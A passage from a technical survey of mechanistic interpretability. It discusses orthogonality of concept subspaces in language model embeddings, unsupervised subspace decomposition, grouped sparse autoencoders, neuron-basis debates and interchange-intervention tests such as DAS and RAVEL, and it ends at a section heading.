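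To their surprise, most unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. Jiang and colleagues offer a possible reason. The text direction for gender is orthogonal to the word direction for language. If training also roughly aligns each concept's text direction with its word direction, the word directions for gender and language will be nearly orthogonal too.

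The ordinary dot product still did worse in some cases. For example, the direction from common to rare words had high cosines with many concepts that it should be independent of, and whitening made these cosines much smaller. In a second model, Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect the meanings of the concepts at all, while the causal inner product did.

### Invented concepts also come out orthogonal

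The main objection is that whitening would make almost any concepts nearly orthogonal. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raised it in a 2024 post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, and also presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR. They mostly address the later work in which Park and colleagues applied the same whitening to hierarchies, such as mammals within animals, and found the orthogonality their theory predicts.

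Golechha and colleagues reran the published code on categories that should not show this pattern. They used five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and a set of emotions, where joy and sadness ought to point in roughly opposite directions. Both sets gave nearly the same orthogonality as the animal categories. The animal categories also gave nearly the same result when a random, untrained matrix replaced the model's word vectors.

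In a model with no more words than dimensions, whitening can make all the word vectors orthogonal to one another. If we call three of six words "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", then divide the bleggs further in any way at all, these categories satisfy every orthogonality relation in the theory, although they are meaningless. Real models have more words than dimensions, so this is only approximately true of them. But even two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Cosines would have to be clearly smaller than that to be evidence about the concepts.

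Near-orthogonality is therefore not evidence that the model represents two concepts separately. The same problem weakens the evidence from overlap between related concepts. If whitening made all word vectors orthogonal and equally long, the differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepting" − "accept" would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract "accept". So shared words may explain part of the overlap between the verb concepts, and may also explain why English-to-French overlaps with French-to-German but hardly at all with German-to-Spanish.

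The finding that word pairs for one concept share a direction has much stronger support. If whitening had erased all structure, "queen" − "king" and "actress" − "actor" would be at right angles, because they share no words. Park and colleagues compared each pair's difference with the average of the other pairs for the same concept. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences aligned with this average much more closely than those of 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The random pairs were measured with the same inner product, so whitening can't explain the gap.

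The tests on text also succeeded. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, and the male-to-female direction did not. Adding the gender vector made "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the odds between "King" and "king". The unchanged odds are weak evidence, though, since a random direction would also leave most odds nearly unchanged.

### Overlap matters when facets occur together

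Even an accurately measured angle doesn't determine how many errors the overlap causes, because that also depends on the mix of texts. With the tilted tone direction, the dot product with b gives the wrong tone for casual law texts and formal sport texts. If those two kinds make up 20% of the collection instead of half, the error rate falls from 50% to 20%, although the directions are the same.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account. If features i and j have directions dᵢ and dⱼ of length 1, and values zᵢ and zⱼ that change from text to text, their *effective interference* is

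Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × (how often both are active) × (average of zᵢzⱼ when both are active).

For example, suppose each feature has value 1 when it occurs. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 that occur together in one text out of a thousand have an effective interference of 0.0005. Two features with a cosine of 0.05 that occur together in half of all texts have an effective interference of 0.025, which is fifty times as large.

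Costa and Tolooshams applied the measure to sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 directions, about 40 of them active at a time, on the language model Pythia-160M. In the most constrained designs, the overall overlap between directions rose during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. Training had separated the directions that were active together and let the others overlap. With fewer constraints, directions that were often active together tended to keep pointing partly the same way, much as related words did in the networks of Prieto and colleagues.

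The score is positive when two parts reinforce each other and negative when they partly cancel. Costa and Tolooshams stress that it doesn't measure harm, because either can help or hurt. Averaging the score can also mislead, because positive and negative values offset each other. For the four texts, the interaction between topic and tone is 0.5 × 3s × t, which is +1.5 for formal law and casual sport and −1.5 for the other two. When all four are equally common, the average is 0, even though half the readings are wrong. Costa and Tolooshams therefore also add up the positive and negative values separately.

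Direct evidence that overlap causes errors in language models is mixed. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) compares the similarity of subspaces with how accurately a model combines facts, using 20 groups of topics in each of nine languages. In eight languages, accuracy was lower when average similarity was higher, with correlations from −0.21 in Chinese to −0.62 in Dutch, but in Vietnamese the correlation was +0.38. Only the three strongest correlations were clearly distinguishable from chance. The similarity of the closest pair of subspaces had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

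### What to report with a claim of orthogonality

"Topic and tone are orthogonal" is only informative if the reader can tell what was compared and what the alternative would have looked like. A usable report includes:

- **The vectors.** State the layer, the estimator, whether the average was subtracted, and whether the subspaces contain patterns or filters. Garg and colleagues prove that the filter and the pattern of one feature can be almost orthogonal to each other. Comparing the filter for tone with the pattern for topic is worse still, because w·a = 0 by construction.
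- **The angles.** Give k, d and all the principal angles along with the overlap score, so that one shared direction doesn't disappear into an average.
- **A lower reference point.** Give the overlap between matched random sets of real sentences, and k/d for comparison.
- **An upper reference point.** Estimate each subspace twice, from separate halves of the data. If the two estimates of the tone subspace overlap by only 0.5, then 0.34 between tone and topic is a large overlap. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) checks stability in a similar way, by resampling the data, and also compares its overlaps with random subspaces.
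- **The inner product.** Give the result for the ordinary dot product and after whitening, and run some nonsense categories through the same steps.
- **The data.** Give the correlation between the two facets and the frequency of each combination, since these determine both the whitened angle and how often the overlap causes errors.

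## Splitting the whole space without labels

Every method so far starts with a named facet and texts labelled for it, so it misses anything the model stores that nobody thought to label. A more ambitious approach takes a large collection of unlabelled embeddings and splits the entire space into subspaces that each carry different information. Retention and leakage can't be measured without labels, so the only guide is how the embeddings are distributed.

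### Why variance is not enough

The obvious method to try first is principal component analysis, which finds the direction with the most variance, then the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. It works on the version of the four texts with topic and tone at right angles. The variance there is 9 along the topic direction and 1 along the tone direction, so the first component is topic and the second is tone.

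But it works only because the two variances differ. Suppose topic and tone count equally, so that x = s·a + t·b. The texts are then at the corners of a square, the variance is 1 in every direction, and any pair of perpendicular axes satisfies PCA equally well. PCA might return the diagonals. Along one diagonal, the formal law text is at √2, the casual sport text is at −√2, and the other two are both at 0, so this component mixes topic with tone. In a real embedding, many facets may have similar variances, and PCA can mix them in the same way. It also returns a ranked list of single directions without grouping them into subspaces, and variance is a poor guide to how much a model relies on a direction.

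The missing information is in where the square's four texts fall along each direction, not in the variances. The correct axes give a simpler pattern, since the texts fall on only two points along the topic direction, +1 and −1, but on three along a diagonal.

### Features that exclude one another

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, turn this observation into a method called *neighbour distance minimisation*. Their argument for it starts from superposition, which is usually explained by saying that features can share dimensions if each is rarely active. They argue that it may matter more whether the features are active at the same time.

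If the previous word is "the", it can't be any other word, so the features for possible previous words are *mutually exclusive* and can share a few dimensions with little risk of confusion. But a text's topic can occur with almost any previous word, so overlap between topic features and previous-word features would cause constant errors. Training should therefore pack mutually exclusive features into one subspace and put independent groups of features at right angles. Each group then works like a variable in a computer program, with "previous word" as the variable and "the" as one of its values.

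Huang and Hahn first checked this in a toy network like the one Elhage and colleagues used. The network had to compress 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions and then reconstruct them. For each input, each group had a 75% chance of having one active feature, chosen at random, and otherwise had none. After training, the reconstruction missed only about 6% of the variance. Features from different groups were always orthogonal, features within a group overlapped, and each group took up five dimensions.

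The arrangement was weaker under other conditions. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, features from different groups seldom occurred together, and the groups overlapped somewhat. With four groups and only 10 dimensions, two of the groups shared space. Real facets are also often neither exclusive nor independent. The words "December" and "Christmas" are an example, and they shared directions in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. The argument is therefore strongest for groups that vary independently.

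### How neighbour distance minimisation works

The method needs only a large collection of embeddings from one layer.

1. Multiply every embedding by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the space, and cut the resulting list of coordinates into small blocks of equal size. Each block is a candidate subspace.
2. For each embedding and each block, find the *nearest neighbour*, meaning the other embedding whose coordinates in that block are closest. Different blocks usually give different neighbours.
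3. Adjust R by gradient descent to make these distances smaller, while keeping it orthogonal.
4. From time to time, estimate the *mutual information* between each pair of blocks, which is how much knowing the contents of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. If the result is above a threshold, merge the two blocks and continue.
5. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

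If hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of the rotated embedding n, and n* is that embedding's nearest neighbour in the block, the quantity to minimise is

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖.

In the square example, we can split four texts, one of each kind, into two one-dimensional blocks. If the blocks are topic and tone, every text has a nearest neighbour at distance 0 in each block, because one other text shares its topic and another shares its tone. If the blocks are the diagonals, the four nearest-neighbour distances in each block are √2, 0, 0 and √2, which average 0.71. Minimising the average distance therefore gives the correct axes, which PCA could not do.

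Another justification doesn't depend on mutually exclusive features. Distances to nearest neighbours give an estimate of *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. Rotation leaves the entropy of the whole embedding unchanged, so if the entropies of the separate blocks go down, the blocks must share less information. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic, in part because the estimate uses the logarithms of the distances, while they minimise the distances themselves.

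In the toy network, the method started with six two-dimensional blocks and merged them into two six-dimensional ones, each depending on only one group of features. It also recovered the right number and sizes of blocks in a case with four groups, where the normalised mutual information was about 0.5 for the two pairs of blocks that belonged together and below 0.03 for all other pairs. With more features (up to 400 in 64 dimensions), the result was close to correct but not perfect, because the rotation sometimes got stuck before reaching the best solution.

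### Tests on GPT-2 Small

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Huang and Hahn used GPT-2 Small because earlier researchers had traced how it solves two simple tasks. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

This earlier work shows which information, such as the starting year, the model must hold at certain points. In a good split, each piece of information should lie in one block. To test this, Huang and Hahn replaced one block at a time with its contents from a different input (patching) and measured how much the model's answer changed. They summarised the effects with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if one block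 accounts for the whole effect. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

A split could score well just because one block is large enough to hold all the information, or has most of the variance. They also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions, and again after dividing it by the block's variance. Three versions of the coefficient for each of five pieces of information give 15 scores per method. The first five rows below show the undivided scores, and the last row averages all 15.

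| Information | Neighbour distance | Clustered autoencoder features | PCA 1 | PCA 2 | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (layer 4) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name (layer 6) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name (layer 8) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| The repeated name itself (layer 8) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
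| Starting year (layer 9) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Average of all 15 scores | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

(The PCA splits use the same block sizes as neighbour distance minimisation. PCA 1 puts the directions with the most variance into the smallest blocks, and PCA 2 puts those with the least variance there.)

For the starting year, changing one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, while changing any other block lowered it by at most 5.4 points. The method did worse in layer 8. Before the scores were divided by variance, it did worse than a split built from sparse autoencoder features on both layer-8 tests. After the division, it scored 0.38 for the position of the repeated name, below both the autoencoder features (0.54) and PCA 1 (0.51).

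The 0.71 is also the best score from 24 combinations of settings, all compared on these same tests. Choosing the best probably doesn't explain the lead over the autoencoder features, since 22 of the 24 combinations scored above 0.56, and Huang and Hahn also chose the best of several settings for that baseline. The choice of text mattered more, since the score at the best settings fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when they collected the embeddings from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of a more varied collection.

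A high score shows that information about the previous token is mostly in one block, but that block could hold other things too. To see what the blocks contain, Huang and Hahn took the contents of a block for one input and searched about 1.2 million embeddings for others that pointed in nearly the same direction within that block. They then looked for what the matching inputs had in common.

In layer 4, this gave 11 blocks. Five encoded the most recent few tokens in slightly different ways. One block each encoded the previous token, the position in the text, whether a token had appeared before, and the topic. The topic block had 32 of the model's 768 dimensions and grouped together, for example, passages about software licences. The remaining two blocks in layer 4 and four of the 13 in layer 9 had no clear meaning. Such blocks can still be important. In layer 8, a block in which nearly all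 embeddings pointed the same way had the largest effect in the test for the position of the repeated name.

### Larger models and smaller facets

Huang and Hahn then applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, models with roughly two billion parameters. Nobody had traced these models in the same detail, so they used prompts whose context contradicts what the model has memorized. One such prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later gives the model "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" to complete. The model can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the prompt. Qwen copied about 60% of the time.

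The experiment used two altered versions of each prompt. In the first, an invented name replaces both mentions of Planck, so the model has no fact to recall. In the second, the invented name replaces only the first mention, which breaks the link to the false statement. In Qwen, taking one 256-dimensional block from the first version made the model copy from the prompt every time, while taking the same block from the second version did not change how often the model answered from memory. A different block, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma also had blocks that mainly affected either copying or recall. In the PCA and random splits, a block that affected one usually affected the other.

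This is good evidence that the method finds meaningful structure in larger models, but it comes from one kind of fact, with the best settings chosen for each model. Huang and Hahn also caution that such a block might hold something that helps to retrieve the remembered fact, such as the name, rather than the fact itself.

The method is less suited to a facet like tone. The smallest blocks in GPT-2 Small had 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn expect variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller subspaces, so tone would probably share a block with something else. Merging can also join facets that someone wants to keep apart. Huang and Hahn expected a city's country and continent to end up in the same block, because the country determines the continent.

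The blocks must also be orthogonal. In the version of the four-text example where the directions are 60° apart, no orthogonal split separates topic from tone. A block free of topic has to lie along w, so the other block has to lie along a, the direction at right angles to w. The texts' positions along a are 3s + t/2, so that block holds the topic and some of the tone.

### Sparse autoencoders and groups of directions

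*Sparse autoencoders*, which Costa and Tolooshams used to study interference, drop the requirement of right angles. To rebuild an embedding h from a few directions in a large dictionary, an encoder computes a value aⱼ for each direction dⱼ, and the reconstruction is the sum of the terms aⱼdⱼ. In the classic design, training minimises

½‖h − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|.

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many directions. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the space has dimensions, so it can represent features in superposition, which an orthogonal split into blocks cannot separate individually.

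The dictionary doesn't show which directions are values of the same variable. Suppose one direction means "the previous token is John" and another means "the previous token is Mary". When the previous token is John, switching off only the first direction leaves the model with no previous token, and switching on only the second leaves it with two. To change John to Mary, a researcher has to know that the directions belong together and change both. A block from neighbour distance minimisation already contains both directions.

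Single directions also represent some features poorly. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine features that fill several dimensions, such as the circles that some models use for days and months. Two perpendicular directions used together can exactly reproduce any position on a circle of radius 1. If the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time, it needs 16 to keep every error below 0.1, and halving the permitted error roughly doubles that number. In general, if a feature has D dimensions and the autoencoder rebuilds it from at most k < D directions at a time, the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((D−k)/k) as the permitted error ε shrinks.

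The penalty on the values makes this *feature splitting* worse. A point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular directions, needs a value of about 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. With a third direction pointing straight at it, the point needs only a single value of 1. The penalty therefore favours adding the third direction, even though the first two were enough to represent the point. This part of the argument applies to the penalty in the formula above. Newer designs that instead keep a fixed number of the largest values may behave differently.

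Dalili and Mahdavi instead make each dictionary entry a small subspace. Their autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has 4,096 groups of six directions, and it keeps the 20 groups with the largest overall values for each token. A group can use several directions at once without penalty, but a penalty discourages it from using more dimensions than it needs. They compared this autoencoder with three standard designs that had the same total number of directions and used the same number of values per token.

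| Measure | Best standard autoencoder | Grouped autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption for ten concept families, such as weekdays and colours (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying which member of the family is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Model performance kept when reconstructions replace the embeddings | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Predicting when a unit is active from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

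*Absorption* measures how much other dictionary entries take over when a feature's main entries are weak or inactive. Groups reduced absorption by about half and gave much more complete information about each family, but they reconstructed the embeddings less accurately. They were also harder to describe in words, which is unsurprising because one group may cover days, months, years and seasons.

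The groups also affected what a model wrote. Deleting the subspace of a group for months cut Mistral-7B's probability of writing a month from 86% to 41% in contexts where a month was expected. In other contexts, adding the group's vector raised that probability from 5.6% to 79%, while comparison vectors never raised it above 8.3%.

### Binding words to positions

Adding up parts is not enough when their arrangement matters. If a sentence's embedding were just the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same embedding. Adding vectors for "subject" and "object" doesn't help, because the sum still doesn't show which noun is the subject and which is the object. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*.

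Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the *tensor product representation*. It describes a structure as a set of *fillers* (such as words), each in a *role* (such as subject). To bind a filler vector f to a role vector r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of numbers written f⊗r. Only then does one add up the grids. For example, let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, we get

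| Sentence | Sum of the grids |
|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 0) over (0, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (0, 1) over (1, 0) |

To recover the subject, one multiplies the grid by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with every other role. The reading vector w for tone works the same way. The recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks use this scheme without anyone having designed it into them. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates an embedding as

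W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + c,

where W is a matrix and c is an offset. It learns W, c and all the filler and role vectors by making the result as close as possible to the network's own embeddings. McCoy and colleagues then put the approximations into the network in place of the real embeddings. The network's behaviour changed little, if at all, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven large language models. They studied one of these, GPT-OSS-20b, most closely, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

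They could also edit the structure. After they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective slot to the object's in the embedding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

The embedding can still be split into subspaces under this scheme, because all the possible grids f⊗r for a fixed role form a subspace. There is one subspace for the subject, another for the object, and so on. The multiplication also makes each subspace a copy of the same space of words. With 10,000 words and 10 roles, a network needs only 10,010 vectors instead of a separate one for each of the 100,000 combinations. It should also be able to handle a word in a role where that word has never appeared. McCoy and colleagues fitted DISCOVER to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist"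 was the subject. Unrelated vectors for each combination could not explain this result.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) goes further, treating tensor products as a general hypothesis about language models and deriving a range of other interpretability methods from it. But DISCOVER requires the researcher to propose the fillers and roles for every input, so it can test a suggested structure but can't find unknown facets.

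### The case for single neurons

All of these methods assume that the model's own units are unsuitable. In a transformer, the relevant units are the *neurons* in the MLP part of each layer. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, neurons are not arbitrary, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Rotating their activations would therefore change what the network computes.

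The usual objection is that neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) made this argument when introducing its work on sparse autoencoders, citing a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several groups challenged this view in 2026.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Much of what looks like a mixture may come from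 a neuron extending its original job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

These percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of another Qwen model, gives firmer numbers. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated it from random text 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions also predicted strong activations token by token. Replacing a deleted neuron's activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues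 accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The vectors that neurons add kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

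However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. This may not carry over to current language models, because Cammarata's results suggest that newer architectures have cleaner neurons. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results of all such studies depend on which prompts researchers test. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations where people most need to know what a model is doing.

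### What would decide between them

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The "John" neuron counts as polysemantic if we judge it by its inputs, but not if we judge it by its output. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% also concerns only what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so a neuron that added unrelated concepts on different occasions would not count as polysemantic.

The methods also describe different things. A neuron describes what one layer adds to the embedding, while a subspace describes part of what the embedding contains after many neurons and attention heads have contributed to it. Both could be interpretable, but knowing what every neuron adds would still not show which contributions make up the topic of a text, or whether they lie at right angles to those for its tone. In the GPT-2 Small test, Huang and Hahn found that blocks of unrotated coordinates scored only 0.21,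 the same as a random rotation. This result isn't evidence against neurons, because those were coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons.

Where neurons and autoencoder features are alternative choices of unit, experiments can compare them directly. If neurons are the right units, a sparse autoencoder trained on their activations should mostly find directions dominated by a single neuron, and explaining a given behaviour should require no more neurons than autoencoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the second prediction, finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

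The fairest way to compare neurons with subspaces is to use each to make the same change in the same model, such as replacing one previous token with another, then measure how many numbers each method must change and how much else in the output changes. The comparison should include random directions and an untrained network, and any written descriptions should be tested on unusual prompts as well as ordinary text.

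The answer may also depend on the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without training or labelled examples. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

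## Testing whether the model uses the subspace

A network may not use a facet that a linear probe can read from its embeddings, as the Othello networks showed. For the four texts, this would happen if the later layers read only the topic, using a vector at right angles to b. The vector w would still read every tone correctly, but changing the tone part would not affect the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites another real case. A linear probe can read a text's moral framing from a pretrained language model, but the framing's direction is nearly orthogonal to the one that determines the model's judgments, and the framing has no measurable effect on them.

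To test whether the model uses the subspace, we have to change the embedding within it and see how the output changes. An arbitrary change is a poor test because it can create an embedding that no text would produce. Most experiments therefore copy the new value from the embedding of another text.

### Swapping part of an embedding

An *interchange intervention*, or patching, runs the model on two texts, a base and a source, and replaces all or part of the base's embedding with the source's. To swap only the contents of a subspace, we replace the base's embedding h_b with

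h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where h_s is the source's embedding and the columns of P are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. PPᵀ is the orthogonal projection onto it. If the subspace is the whole space, PPᵀ changes nothing and the result is simply h_s.

For example, if the base is the casual law text and the source is the formal sport text, swapping the tone should give the formal law text. When topic and tone are at right angles, the base is at (3, −1) and the source is at (−3, 1). Swapping the second coordinate moves the base to (3, 1), the position of the formal law text.

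With the tilted tone direction, no orthogonal swap gives the formal law text. Swapping along b gives 3a − 2b, which is more casual than the original text, because the source's sport topic lowers its dot product with b. Swapping along w gives 2a + b, which weakens the topic just as adding a multiple of w did. An oblique swap, which adds b·wᵀ(h_s − h_b), gives exactly the formal law text. The standard formula doesn't allow oblique swaps, so a failed swap may mean only that the facets overlap.

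*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns P from the model's own outputs:

1. Name the variable that the model supposedly uses, and work out what it should output for each pair of texts if that variable took the source's value.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions.
3. Run the model on the base text with the subspace swapped, and compute the cross-entropy loss, −log of the probability it gives to the expected output.
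4. Adjust P by gradient descent to lower this loss, leaving the model's weights alone.
5. Score the result on new pairs.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the model's top answer after the swap is the expected one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory behind such tests. In this theory, a simple algorithm describes a network if corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network have corresponding effects.

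DAS learns from the model's outputs, so it can find a subspace that affects them. But because it searches for any subspace that changes the output in the intended way, it may find one that the network doesn't normally use.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Swapping a good subspace should change the target facet and leave the others unchanged. Swapping the entire embedding would also turn a casual text formal, but it would replace the topic too. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests both requirements.

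To test whether a subspace holds a city's continent, researchers give the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the subspace's contents with those from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". When they make the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For its 3,552 cities, the attributes are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

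There are three scores:

- *Cause* is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the source's.
- *Iso* is the share of questions about the other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.
- *Disentangle* is the average of the two.

A method that changed nothing would score about 50% by this formula, and so would one that perfectly replaced everything. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, at the last token of the entity's name, and reported results from each method's best layer. They also introduced a multi-task version of DAS, whose loss penalises changes to the other attributes.

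| What the method swaps | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace from linear probes | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Subspace from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace from multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Multi-task DAS did best, using subspaces with about 4% of the dimensions, but its score of 60% is not far above the score expected from doing nothing. Separation also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked.

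Multi-task DAS could separate a city's language from its continent, but it couldn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The first failure is unsurprising, because a city's country largely determines its language. Latitude and longitude are much less correlated, though both are numbers of the same kind. All five supervised methods had difficulty with these pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than the methods. But all five looked for neurons or linear subspaces, so a non-linear separation might still exist.

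### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A swap can have exactly the intended effect without involving the route the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three neurons. It multiplies its input x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the neurons' values, then takes the dot product of these with the weights (0, 2, 1) to get the output:

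x → (x, 0, x) → 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The network thus copies its input, and the three neurons have different roles:

- The first neuron is *disconnected*. It varies with the input, but the output ignores it.
- The second is *dormant*. It would affect the output, but it is 0 for every input.
- The third carries the input to the output.

A base input of 1 gives neuron values (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's third neuron value with the source's gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose we instead swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third neuron. The source's dot product with v exceeds the base's by 4/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base's neuron values. They become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5.

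The disconnected neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the swap moves part of this difference onto the dormant neuron, which is connected to the output. Swapping either neuron alone would have had no effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion* because someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that v carries the input.

They found a larger case in GPT-2 Small, on the names task used earlier to test neighbour distance minimisation. In this task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave something to someone, and the model has to answer "Mary". The model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP neurons in layer 8 contribute little to this, but DAS still found a direction in their activations that seemed to carry the order of the names.

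The main measure was the *logit difference*, the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A drop of 100% means the two names are equally likely, and a larger drop means the wrong name is more likely.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One DAS direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
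| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping all the neurons made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while swapping a single direction among them cut the logit difference almost in half. The layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later in the model. When Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's component in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared.

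The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Every part of the residual stream is connected to at least one later component, so for this test they counted a part as disconnected if the three most relevant attention heads don't read it. The direction also closely matched the one that those heads' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

The MLP result could also mean that the layer really carries the order of the names, in two subspaces whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely. By their argument, almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain a direction like the one found here, and it would be odd if all those layers took part in the task. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. They therefore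 recommend running DAS on the residual stream, through which all the information at a token must pass, and checking the result by other means.

### The dispute over the illusion

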